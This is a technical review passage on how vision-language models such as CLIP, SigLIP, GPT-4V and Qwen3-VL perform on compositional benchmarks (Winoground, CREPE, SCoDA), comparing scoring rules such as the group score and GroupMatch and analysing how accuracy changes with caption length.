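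Generative models scored poorly in early tests on Winoground. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (Pandey, 2023) turned the captions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mug is in the grass. BLIP got a group score of 1.5% and MiniGPT-4 got 5.75%. Chance is 6.25% in this format, which requires four correct yes-or-no answers, compared with 16.7% in the original format.

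Scores rose quickly after that. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V by showing it one photo with two captions, or one caption with two photos, and asking it to choose. Its group score was 39.25%, which rose to 58.75% when it was asked to describe the relevant parts of the picture before answering. All four choices still had to be right, so chance is again 6.25%. The paper compares the scores with 16.7%, which understates how far GPT-4V was above chance.

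| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, direct answer | 69.25% | 46.25% | 39.25% |
| GPT-4V, description first | 75.25% | 68.75% | 58.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, filtered scene graph | 76.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | | | 69.75% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The GPT-4.1 result comes from *Test-Time Matching* by Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), who also argue for more lenient scoring. The Qwen results come from *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* by Bhattacharya (2026). Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, does better than GPT-4V did with its descriptions.

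GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the strongest models can probably score higher than 69.75% now. Newer closed models are harder to test in the same way. Zhu and colleagues needed the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and they used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide them as of October 2025.

### What describing the picture adds

Most of GPT-4V's improvement was in the image score. In one item, the caption describes coffee being poured before it is ground. When asked directly, GPT-4V chose the photo of someone pouring coffee that was already ground. When it described both photos first, it identified beans going into a grinder in the other photo and chose correctly.

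Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4V describe the photo and GPT-4 choose a caption from the description alone. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, it reached a text score of 78.75%, close to the 80.0% that GPT-4V got when it could look at the photo again. The descriptions evidently contained most of what was needed. GPT-4V could therefore often recognize how the parts fitted together and still choose wrongly when it had to answer at once, much like the models that could count CLEVR objects and add the numbers but not do both together. However, the descriptions were not neutral, because GPT-4V had been given the question before it wrote them.

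In the best set-up, GPT-4V's text score was 85% both on captions that swap colours and on those that swap numbers. It was only 44% on items about what happened before or will happen next, and 56% on items that depend on directions from an object's own point of view. These categories have only 16 items each, but the scores suggest that inference and perspective had become bigger obstacles than matching a colour to the right object.

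A scene graph is a more structured kind of description. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, had models write one for the picture and then answer with it in view. They compared this with an ordinary request to think step by step. The group scores were:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Scene graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
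| GPT-4V | 33.5% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Sphinx | 16.3% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.3% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 4.5% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

For GPT-4V, most of the gain comes from ordinary step-by-step prompting. The scene graph adds 2.3 points, or about nine items out of 400. It helps InstructBLIP more, but that model still scores far below GPT-4V.

Bhattacharya built scene graphs from the captions instead of the pictures. A parser breaks each caption into triples such as (dog, chasing, cat). Qwen first picks out the triples that fit the photo and then uses them to judge the whole caption. This raised its group score from 62.8% to 66.0%, a gain of 13 items. Putting all the triples in the prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 27.5% to 20.3%, perhaps because the model relied on the list and made less use of the photo. A related adjustment to CLIP and BLIP scores made no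 difference. The paper gives the chance group score as 6.3% instead of 16.7%, which makes CLIP's 9.0% look better than guessing.

The same paper tests what Qwen relies on by altering the captions. Hiding the objects cut its group score to 33.8%, and exchanging subject and object cut it to 43.0%. If the exchange turned every caption into the other caption in its pair, a model that kept track of roles would choose the wrong photo nearly every time and score close to zero. Bhattacharya takes the 43.0% as a sign of partial sensitivity to structure, but the result is hard to interpret because many Winoground captions differ in where an adjective or a number goes, and exchanging subject and object doesn't necessarily reverse that.

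*COCO-Tree* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) adds a separate language model, which splits a caption such as "the bird eats the snake" into "bird eats" and "snake gets eaten" and lists what one would expect to see if each were true. The vision-language model checks the photo for these things, and the result counts towards the final score. The paper reports improvements of 5–10% over the baselines across four benchmarks, including Winoground.

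In their preliminary comparison, the same LLaVA-1.5-7B model got a group score of 17.5% when they judged it by the words it generated, 27.5% by the likelihood it assigned to the caption, and 29.25% by the probability it assigned to "yes". The scoring method made more difference than most of the prompting techniques, so small gaps between scores from different papers mean very little.

### Dual encoders have not kept up

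Zhu and colleagues measured a group score of 10.25% for SigLIP-B16, a more recent dual encoder than CLIP. In October 2026, Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders on CompoSET, which uses the same three measures, and all 22 scored at or below chance. Training specifically for composition has not closed the gap on Winoground either. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports relatively small gains for its modified CLIP and suggests that the benchmark's inherent difficulty may explain why.

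Pandey's explanation, which fits Diwan and colleagues' diagnosis, is that taking the cosine between two finished vectors does not allow reasoning about the photo and the caption together. FLAVA got a group score of 9.0% when it compared separate vectors and 14.25% when it processed the photo and caption jointly. *BEiTScore* (2026), a fairly small model that also processes them jointly, outperforms both FLAVA and VinVL.

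Joint processing alone can't explain why today's generative models score higher, because UNITER and VisualBERT also process image and text jointly and scored below chance. The generative models also have much larger language components and far more training, and no experiment here varies one of these factors alone. Still, Winoground is not simply unfair, because GPT-4.1 could not pass 70% of the items if the photos were too blurry or the captions too odd.

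A model could also do well on Winoground because the items were in its training data. Thrush and colleagues published the dataset on Hugging Face in 2022, with the correct pairings, so the training data of any model trained on the web since then may include it. The photos could also have appeared separately with Getty's own descriptions. GPT-4V's results don't look like memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers would not gain 19.5 points from describing the photos, or do so much worse on questions of timing. That argument is only suggestive, and it doesn't cover GPT-4.1 or Qwen. The obvious check would be to test the models on a few hundred new items in the same style, with photos that have never been online.

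## The dispute over how Winoground is scored

SigLIP-B16 has a Winoground group score of 10.25%, which is below chance, and GPT-4.1 has one of 69.75%. Zhu and colleagues, who measured both, argue that the group score's rule for passing an item is too strict and hides much of what the models can do. Their paper was released as a preprint in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They keep the photos, the captions and the model's four scores for each item, and change only the rule for passing.

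Let s₁₂ stand for the score of photo 1 with caption 2, and so on, where photo 1 belongs with caption 1 and photo 2 with caption 2. Under the new rule, GroupMatch, a model passes an item if the correct pairing has the higher total:

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

The group score demands more, since s₁₁ and s₂₂ must each be higher than both s₁₂ and s₂₁. Every item that passes the group score therefore passes GroupMatch too, but many items pass only GroupMatch:

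| Model | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| Chance | 16.7% | 50% |

Random guessing also succeeds more often under GroupMatch. Two photos and two captions can be paired in only two ways, and random scores favour each equally often, so chance is 1/2, compared with 1/6 for the group score. Zhu and colleagues prove that for k photos and k captions, chance is (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! for the group score and 1/k! for GroupMatch, or 1/60 and 1/6 respectively when k = 3.

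### Three effects in four scores

Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, show why the two rules can disagree so widely. They split an item's four scores into an average, m, and three effects, here called a, b and g:

s₁₁ = m + a + b + g
s₁₂ = m + a − b − g
s₂₁ = m − a + b − g
s₂₂ = m − a − b + g

The image effect, a, is positive if photo 1 scores higher than photo 2 whatever the caption. The caption effect, b, is positive if caption 1 scores higher than caption 2 whatever the photo. The pairing effect, g, is the remainder, and it is positive if the model favours the correct combinations. Only g indicates whether the model has matched the captions to the right photos.

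The model picks the right caption for photo 1 when s₁₁ − s₁₂, which equals 2(g + b), is positive, and for photo 2 when 2(g − b) is positive. It passes the text score when both are positive, which means g > |b|. By the same reasoning, the image score requires g > |a|, and the group score requires both conditions. In GroupMatch, a and b cancel out. The correct pairing's total exceeds the other pairing's by 4g, so g only has to be above zero.

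Here is an item, with invented scores, that passes one rule and fails the other:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photo 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The correct pairing totals 0.56 and the wrong one 0.55, so the item passes GroupMatch. But the model gives caption 1 the higher score for both photos and photo 1 the higher score for both captions, so the item fails the text, image and group scores. The pairing effect is 0.0025, much smaller than the image effect of 0.0125 and the caption effect of 0.0075.

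A group score below chance is therefore ambiguous. The 1/6 figure assumes that a, b and g are equally likely to be the largest in size, which is true when all four scores are random. In that case g is the largest a third of the time, and positive in half of those cases. Real scores don't fit this assumption. Captions made of the same words probably get similar vectors, which keeps b and g small, while two unrelated photos can differ a lot in how well they fit either caption, which makes a large. If a is large and the sign of g is random, a model would almost never pass the group score but would pass GroupMatch half the time. A model that preferred the wrong pairing would score below 50% on GroupMatch.

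Delisle and Perona overlook this when they interpret their results on CompoSET. For items in which two objects swap colours, 21 of their 22 dual encoders had group scores of 5.8% or less, and Delisle and Perona infer that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment. That may be true, but one can't tell from the group score and would have to look at the sign of g.

Anudeep and Poddar did this for Winoground. One version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, had a group score of only 9.0%, but g was positive in 258 of the 400 items (64.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.7% to 69.0%), so the model tends to favour the right pairing. On What's Up, the same size of CLIP seems to have no preference. Zhu and colleagues arranged the benchmark's left-right pictures into two sets of Winoground-style items, and CLIP's group score was zero on both. Its GroupMatch scores were 40.8% and 55.9%. With about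 a hundred items in each set, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

### How much ability does GroupMatch reveal?

There is a good argument for ignoring the image effect. A clear close-up of a mug and some grass may fit any caption about mugs and grass better than a cluttered photo does, regardless of which is inside which. Zhu summed up in an interview with Danelski (2026), *Making AI smarter without more training data*: "Sometimes, the problem isn't the model. It's how we're using it".

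But ranking photos for a caption is one of the main uses of dual encoders, and the image effect can decide which photo comes first. A higher total for the two correct combinations doesn't help someone who searches for grass in a mug and gets a mug in grass. It is reasonable to measure both whether a model's scores contain information about the pairing, as GroupMatch does, and whether they lead to the right answer on all four choices, as the group score does.

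The jump from 10.25% to 67% also overstates how much information there is. If a model can solve some items and picks at random on the rest, a GroupMatch score of 67% means that it can solve 34% of all items. The same calculation gives 20% for CLIP-B16 and 83% for GPT-4.1. Winoground's easiest items can't fully account for these results. Diwan and colleagues tagged 30 items as not really compositional, and a model that got all 30 right and picked at random on the others would score about 54%.

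GroupMatch also helps the model by assuming that each photo goes with exactly one caption, so a model that is confident about one photo can match the other by elimination. Zhu and colleagues found that SigLIP-B16 was right 62.0% of the time when it chose a caption for each photo separately and 67.0% of the time under one-to-one matching, so the assumption adds about five points. Most of the remaining increase from 10.25% comes from replacing a rule that requires four correct comparisons with one that requires a single comparison.

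They also used SigLIP-B16 to match all 800 photos to all 800 captions at once, without indicating which photos and captions belonged to the same item. It matched 44.4% correctly, which they present as a large improvement on the group score. However, a model that always found the right item and then chose between its two captions at random would get 50% on average.

The claim that GPT-4.1 has overtaken people compares scores calculated under different rules. The human score of 85.5% is a group score, and people would score at least as high under GroupMatch. For example, the magnifying-glass item fails the group score because one caption got the same score with both photos. It would pass GroupMatch if more workers accepted the other caption for its own photo than for the wrong one.

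If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, their group score of 85.5% converts to about 91% under GroupMatch, level with GPT-4.1. The same assumption would convert GPT-4.1's group score of 69.75% to 82%, well below its actual 91.38%, so the estimate for people may be too low as well. Recalculating the human score from the workers' original votes would settle this.

### Retraining on the test

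Zhu and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have merely switched to an easier rule. They point out that a model can convert a GroupMatch pass into a group-score pass. Their method, SimpleMatch, trains the model on the pairing with the higher total score until the model has memorised it. Wherever that pairing was right, the new scores satisfy the stricter group-score rule.

SimpleMatch works, but it would also raise a guesser's expected group score from 16.7% to 50%, as the paper notes, so a higher score after SimpleMatch is not enough to show hidden ability. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious about this in the preprint, where they wrote that there was "nothing wrong with evaluating models using GroupScore" and called the gap between the rules an "arbitrage opportunity". In the corresponding passage of the conference version, they wrote that the group score "imposes unnecessary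 constraints".

Their second method, Test-Time Matching, is more interesting because it can correct some of the model's mistakes. It goes through the test in rounds:

1. Score every item and treat the pairing with the higher total as its provisional answer, or pseudo-label.
2. Keep only the items where that total wins by at least a certain threshold.
3. Train the model on those pairings as if they were correct.
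4. Lower the threshold and repeat with the retrained model, until nearly every item is included.

The model's most confident answers are more often right, so it learns from the more reliable examples first. For SigLIP-B16 on Winoground, about 21% of items met the first threshold, and ten rounds raised the GroupMatch score from 67.0% to 72.5%. Keeping the threshold fixed gave 70.1%. Starting the threshold at zero and raising it gave no improvement, because the model memorised all its mistakes in the first round. CLIP-B16 rose from 60.0% to 65.4%, and SmolVLM-256M, a very small generative model, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

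These gains can't come from the change of rule, since the "before" and "after" scores both use GroupMatch. Zhu and colleagues also tried tests with one photo and several captions, where the two rules are identical. SigLIP-B16 gained five to six points on each of four parts of SugarCrepe. On the two parts of What's Up, where each photo has four captions and chance is 25%, CLIP-B32 rose from 30.6% to 56.8% and from 30.9% to 49.9%.

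The most dramatic result is on one of the left-right sets, where CLIP-B32 went from 40.8% to 95.9%. If the model had only memorised its own first answers, it would have stayed at 40.8%, so it must have learned something that carried over between items. But a test about "left" and "right" is unusually easy to learn this way, because the model only has to sort the pictures into two groups and attach the correct word to each. It will match the words to the correct groups if its most confident early answers are mostly correct, but if they are mostly wrong, the same training could plausibly push the score towards zero.

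That makes the choice of starting threshold important. Zhu and colleagues usually chose one that 15–30% of items met, but they went outside this range when doing so gave better results, including on some of these What's Up sets. Finding out which threshold gives better results requires checking the answers, so the method was not entirely unsupervised in those cases. The choice mattered less on Winoground, where all three starting thresholds they compared gave gains.

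Test-Time Matching shows that CLIP can learn to tell left from right from about a hundred unlabeled pairs of pictures. It doesn't show that CLIP could already do so, because retraining changes the model. Nor does it show systematicity, since the model is trained and scored on the same items. A test of systematicity would retrain the model on some items and score it on new combinations.

### Replies from 2026

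The group score has remained in use so far. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) uses it as the main measure, and so do Delisle and Perona in October.

In a November paper, Anudeep and Poddar respond directly to GroupMatch and take a position between the two rules. They remove the image effect without changing which caption the model picks for each photo. Their method, mean-erasure, averages the two caption vectors and removes the part of each photo's vector that points in that direction. This changes the scores in much the same way as subtracting each photo's average score. In the invented item above, photo 1's scores would become 0.01 and −0.01, and photo 2's would become 0.005 and −0.005. The model still picks caption 1 for photo 2, so it still fails the item.

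They prove that the group score after mean-erasure always equals the text score before it. For CLIP ViT-B/32, mean-erasure raises the group score from 9.0% to 31.0%, which is less than half of the model's GroupMatch score of 64.5%. The other 33.5 points come from items where the model picks the wrong caption for one photo, but by a smaller margin than it picks the right caption for the other. GroupMatch counts these items as successes, which is debatable because the model would caption one of the two photos wrongly if it saw that photo alone.

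The 31.0% is less impressive than it looks, because removing the image effect also raises chance from 16.7% to 25%. The corrected score was 22.7%, slightly below chance, on the 233 items that swap relations, and 35.5% on the 141 that swap objects. The image effect explains much of why this version of CLIP scores below chance on Winoground, but very little of why it scores so far below people.

The correction also depends on knowing both captions. When Anudeep and Poddar used the average of an unrelated pair of captions instead, the group score fell to 7.0%. They then estimated the direction from the captions that best matched each photo, which is closer to what a search engine could do. The group score was 14.5% with two captions and 8.75% with sixteen, the latter slightly worse than with no correction.

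The best evidence that better scoring can't replace a better model comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generative model that takes its image features from CLIP ViT-L/14. Its text score was 46.75%, while that version of CLIP scored 28.25% on its own. The image effect plays no part in the text score, so removing it could not have closed this gap. LLaVA's advantage might come from receiving separate features for many small patches of the photo instead of a single vector, and from having a large language model to interpret them.

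## CREPE and SCoDA: what happens as captions grow

Winoground's 400 items are too few to show how accuracy depends on caption length or on how familiar a caption's combinations are. CREPE varies both. Ma and colleagues built it from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that crowd workers annotated with scene graphs and short descriptions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

Measuring systematicity requires knowing which combinations appeared in a model's training data. Ma and colleagues ran a parser over the captions of three training sets, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M (the numbers are millions of images), to list the atoms and compounds in each caption. A compound is an attribute attached to an object, as in "black dog", or two objects joined by a relation, as in "man hugs child".

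Ma and colleagues used these lists to sort the test captions into "seen compounds", "unseen compounds" (whose atoms are all familiar) and "unseen atoms". Because this requires public training data, they could not test OpenAI's CLIP and instead tested public models of the same type.

Each model scored one true caption for part of a photo, such as "a grill on top of the porch", and four false ones that each replaced a single atom, such as "a grill underneath the porch". Recall@1 is the share of photos for which the true caption scores highest, and random guessing would give 20%.

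| Model and training set | Seen compounds | Unseen compounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-12M | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 55.3% | 42.8% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 59.1% | 47.9% |

The models trained on the most data had the best scores and also the largest drops, of up to 12 points. ViT-L/14 is much larger than ViT-B/32, but its drop was nearly as big.

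The drop disappeared with another kind of false caption. For "a pink car", one of these captions is "a blue car and a pink toy", which keeps both atoms but attaches each to something else. ViT-B/32 scored 52.3% on seen compounds and 54.8% on unseen ones, against a chance level of 14.3%. Ma and colleagues suspect that these captions are easier to reject because they are longer and contain more errors, but a general weakness with new combinations should still have lowered the score on unseen compounds at least slightly.

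The labels that mark compounds as seen or unseen are also doubtful. The published examples of compounds unseen in LAION-400M include "a cat on the sofa" and "boat on the water", and it is hard to believe that 400 million web captions contain neither. In a sample of 20 LAION captions, the parser found only about 40% of the compounds made of two objects and a relation. Ma and colleagues reply that such errors put familiar combinations in the unseen group, which makes that group easier and the measured drop smaller than the real one.

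Their reply holds only if the seen and unseen groups are otherwise alike. They report that simple captions such as "purple couch" dominate the seen group for LAION, while the unseen group has more relations. ViT-B/16, a mid-sized model, had particular trouble with "on", which it often confused with "off". Some of the drop may reflect the difference between adjectives and relations. Comparing relations only with other relations would have removed this doubt.

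Better evidence comes from Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They replace the division into seen and unseen with a graded measure, pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words. PMI is zero if two words appear together as often as expected from their separate frequencies, and negative if they appear together less often. Two common words can therefore have a low PMI, so the measure distinguishes rare combinations from rare words.

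Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from a standard list alongside something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the listed object. The model was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the highest. Across four model sizes, the gap shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

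The image generator might draw unusual pairs less clearly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other things into real photographs. The difference on these edited photos was 10 points. Training on such photos cut it to 1 point but hardly changed the pattern on the generated pictures. The pattern also appeared in LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image network.

These results support the claim that CLIP handles familiar combinations better, and they fit the finding by Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues that generalisation is a matter of degree. But the task is to name one object in an unusual combination, which is closer to recognising the cyan cubes in CLEVR than to working out who is doing what to whom.

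### From four atoms to twelve

For productivity, a program follows the links in a photo's scene graph at random until it has collected between 4 and 12 atoms. It crops the photo to the area that contains them. A template turns four atoms into a caption, and GPT-3 writes the captions with five or more. Each true caption competes with five false ones of a single kind, so chance is 16.7%. For "yellow vase on top of television", the three kinds look like this:

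- Replaced: "red vase on top of television"
- Swapped: "yellow television on top of vase"
- Negated: "there is no yellow vase on top of television"

Recall@1 against replaced atoms fell as captions grew:

| Model | 4 atoms | 5 atoms | 8 atoms | 12 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 28.7% | 23.3% | 18.6% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| FLAVA | 29.2% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
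| ALBEF | 38.7% | 32.9% | 26.5% | 24.3% |

CLIP started only 12 to 14 points above chance and ended near it. The larger version scored slightly higher throughout but fell about as far. Ma and colleagues concluded in 2022 that neither model size nor training set size clearly affected productivity. ALBEF and FLAVA also declined, although their training data included Visual Genome images.

Caption length explains only part of the fall. Captions with up to four atoms came from templates, while GPT-3 wrote the longer ones. FLAVA lost 13 points between four and five atoms and almost nothing afterwards. CLIP and ALBEF kept falling beyond five atoms, so the switch to GPT-3 can't account for their whole decline.

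Scores on the other kinds of false caption don't show a clear decline. On negated captions, CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 15.9% at four atoms to 38.9% at twelve. On swapped captions, most models scored near or below chance at every length, and the four-atom scores come from only 27 items.

Many of the captions meant to be false are also faulty. When people checked a sample, 91.6% of the replaced captions were actually false, but only 70.1% of the swapped ones were. If errors are independent, all five captions are false in 64% of items with replaced captions (0.916⁵) but only 17% of items with swapped ones (0.701⁵). In the remaining items, even a perfect model would face more than one correct answer. Some replaced captions make little sense even without the photo, such as "a laptop and paper on a matrix". Udandarao and colleagues found that CREPE is among the benchmarks whose true and false captions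 differ most in likelihood.

Longer captions were easier when Ma and colleagues had models pick an image's true caption from 1,508 captions, the rest of them written for other images. The LAION version of ViT-L/14 rose from 22.1% at four atoms to 40.3% at twelve. A short caption may fit several photos, whereas a long one offers many details to match, and the models could evidently use them. The decline with length appeared when the captions differed by a single atom.

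### Does the model miss the part or lose it in the whole?

A model that rejects the right caption for a brown sofa may have failed to recognise the colour. SCoDA, which Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Where Does Composition Break?*, therefore tests each primitive both in a minimal caption and in the full one. Like CREPE, it uses Visual Genome, with about 4,100 photos and captions of up to 12 primitives. Each longer caption keeps all the primitives of the previous one and adds one more.

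Suppose the full caption is "a dark brown sofa in a living room", which has four primitives. The test replaces each in turn and makes the same replacement in a minimal caption. Here is one possible set of results:

| Replacement | Minimal caption | Minimal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa → chair | "There is a sofa in the image" | right | right |
| living room → kitchen | "There is a living room in the image" | right | right |
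| dark brown → green | "There is a dark brown sofa" | right | wrong |
| in → outside | "The sofa is in the living room" | wrong | wrong |

"Right" means that the true caption scored higher than the altered one, so a guesser is right half the time. Recognition (Rec) is the share of right answers with minimal captions, here 3/4, and the share with full captions (Comp) is 2/4. The integration gap is the fraction of recognition that is lost in the full caption:

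gap = 1 − Comp/Rec = 1 − 0.50/0.75 = 33%

The error on "in" doesn't add to the gap, because the model made it in both settings. For the published results, Gandhi and colleagues average Rec and Comp over many captions before dividing. The table gives some of those results, with approximate accuracy on full captions worked out from the first two columns:

| Model | Recognition | Gap | Full captions | SugarCrepe |
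|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 69.5% | 2.28% | 67.9% | 81.0% |
| NegCLIP | 72.8% | 3.02% | 70.6% | 85.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6% | 3.72% | 69.9% | 87.0% |
| MACCO | 70.8% | 0.43% | 70.5% | 84.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.2% | 2.86% | 72.1% | 84.4% |
| PE-CLIP | 75.7% | −1.02% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 0.18% | 89.6% | 94.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 86.1% | 1.75% | 84.6% | 91.3% |

NegCLIP, CE-CLIP and MACCO are versions of CLIP with extra training meant to improve composition. CE-CLIP gained the most on SugarCrepe. It also scores about two points higher than CLIP on full captions, but its gap is wider than CLIP's because its recognition improved even more.

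A random guesser has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone isn't an achievement. Qwen3-VL-8B's result is more impressive because its recognition is nearly 90% and its gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People got about 94% in both settings.

For CLIP, recognition was by far the bigger problem. It was wrong on 30.5% of the minimal captions, and its error rate on the full captions was only about 1.6 points higher. But "recognition" here includes some composition. "There is a dark brown sofa" joins a colour to an object, and "The sofa is in the living room" joins two objects by a relation. If a model can't combine these, its failure lowers its recognition score but doesn't affect the gap between minimal and full captions.

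For most dual encoders, the gap also widened as captions got longer, which the averages don't show. Their recognition stayed fairly level while their accuracy on full captions declined. PE-CLIP did better with full captions when they were short, but lost this advantage as they got longer. The gap stayed much more stable for the generative models and for LongCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on long captions.

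### What kind of addition hurts

Captions can grow by gaining objects, attributes or relations. To separate these effects, Gandhi and colleagues wrote questions with one true caption and four false ones, all altering primitives of the same type, so chance is 20%. For each type t, they fitted a linear regression:

Recall@1ₜ = αₜ + βₜ,ₒ × objects + βₜ,ₐ × attributes + βₜ,ᵣ × relations + error

Each β estimates how many percentage points one more primitive adds or removes while the other two counts stay the same. These are the values for captions with all three types:

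| Model | Type altered | Per object | Per attribute | Per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | Object | −3.3 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| | Attribute | −1.2 | −4.8 | +0.8 |
| | Relation | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Object | −1.6 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| | Attribute | +0.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| | Relation | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Models get worse at attributes mainly when a caption names more attributes, and worse at objects mainly when it names more objects. Gandhi and colleagues call this effect self-load, and they call the effect of adding other types cross-load. Self-load reduced accuracy in all 105 estimates across their 15 models, and the reduction was statistically significant in 96. The pattern is weaker for relations. Extra objects lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on relation questions more than extra relations did.

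Gandhi and colleagues describe these estimates as controlled for word count, but they add only the part of the word count that the numbers of objects, attributes and relations don't explain. As they acknowledge, this can't change the coefficients. If an extra attribute hurts performance only because it makes the caption longer, the coefficient for attributes still includes that effect.

The cross-load results are better evidence against a pure length effect. Adding a relation also makes a caption longer, but it did not lower CLIP's accuracy on attributes.

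Another possible explanation is the scoring. If a caption has one attribute, all four false captions must alter that attribute. If it has four, each false caption may alter a different one, and the model has to be right about all four. Suppose a model recognises each attribute 94% of the time, independently of the others, and always rejects a false version of an attribute it has recognised. It will then answer 94% of questions correctly when the false captions alter one attribute and 88% when they alter two. This fall of about 6 points is close to Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.4, even though the supposed model has no difficulty combining attributes.

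The integration test avoids this problem because it compares captions two at a time and averages the results. In that test, the generative models' accuracy on full captions declined little with length, so their self-load may come largely from having more attributes to get right. That can't fully explain self-load in most dual encoders, because their accuracy on full captions fell in the integration test too.

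It may also help explain a result on CREPE. Gandhi and colleagues found that the generative models had the highest recall on both shorter and longer captions, but that their recall also fell most steeply as captions got longer. If the false captions replace atoms at random, five of them will together alter about three different atoms in a four-atom caption and about four in a twelve-atom one. The generative models also started well above chance, so their recall had more room to drop.

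### Crowding in the text vectors

Gandhi and colleagues looked for self-load inside the text networks of CLIP and seven of its variants by measuring the distance between the vectors of a true caption and its altered versions. The captions contained only objects and attributes. This time they controlled for length by comparing captions with the same number of words.

In all eight models, additions of the same type as the altered word shrank the distance more than additions of the other type. When the altered word was an attribute, each further attribute shrank CLIP's distance by 9.9% of its value for captions with a single attribute, and each further object shrank it by 6.2%. When the altered word was an object, each further object shrank the distance by 6.8% and each further attribute by 3.2%.

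This is the best evidence that self-load isn't just a product of the scoring, because averaging distances doesn't penalise a model for having more parts to get right. The link to wrong answers is less direct, since a model can give two captions very similar vectors and still rank them correctly.

In an earlier study, *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their text vectors. It recovered 13.2% of captions exactly from CLIP ViT-B/32's vectors, and using a text network trained specifically for this task raised the figure to 92.9%. With CLIP's vectors, the success rate was 71% lower for captions with two different objects than for those with one. A single vector can therefore hold the information, but CLIP's training doesn't make its text network store it in a form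 that is easy to recover.

### Dilution or failed composition?

Replacing one word changes a quarter of the atoms in a four-atom caption but only a twelfth of those in a twelve-atom caption. In the longer caption, the replacement may have too little effect on the score, which would be a different problem from failing to combine the parts.

But dilution alone need not cause errors. Suppose a text network averages the vectors of a caption's parts, and "sofa" matches a photo with a score of 0.30 and "chair" with 0.26. In a one-part caption, "sofa" scores 0.04 higher. With ten parts, the margin shrinks to 0.004, but the "sofa" caption still scores higher because the other nine parts contribute equally to both captions. (This ignores small effects from the length of the vectors.) The choice changes only if something else disturbs the scores by more than this smaller margin, for example if replacing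 one word changes how the network represents the words around it.

One can test for such disturbances by adding words that carry no new visual information. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put copies of "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence descriptions of photographs. All four models they tested became worse at matching the descriptions to the photos, and SigLIP and SigLIP 2 did much worse after only one or two copies. Swapping the two sentences also lowered every model's score, by 8.5 points for SigLIP 2. The meaning hardly changed, so these losses come from the position of the words.

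SigLIP 2 is also one of the two models whose integration gap widened most sharply on SCoDA's longest captions. Some of that gap may therefore come from sensitivity to position. Gandhi and colleagues could check this by padding the minimal captions to the length of the full ones.

LongCLIP points the same way. Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *Long Story Short*, compared models on long descriptions and on SugarCrepe++, a successor to SugarCrepe that adds paraphrases of the true captions:

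| Model | Matching long descriptions | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.0% | 53.3% |
| LongCLIP | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| LSS | 78.7% | 61.8% |
| NegCLIP | 73.4% | 63.7% |

LongCLIP handles long text much better than CLIP but is barely better at composition, so its stable gap in SCoDA could reflect its ability to handle length. The two abilities are still connected. Salazar and colleagues trained LSS on the same long captions as LongCLIP, and it improved at both. NegCLIP also improved at both, even though it trained only on short captions. Salazar and colleagues suspect that LongCLIP gained less because its training kept the network's representation of early word positions fixed.

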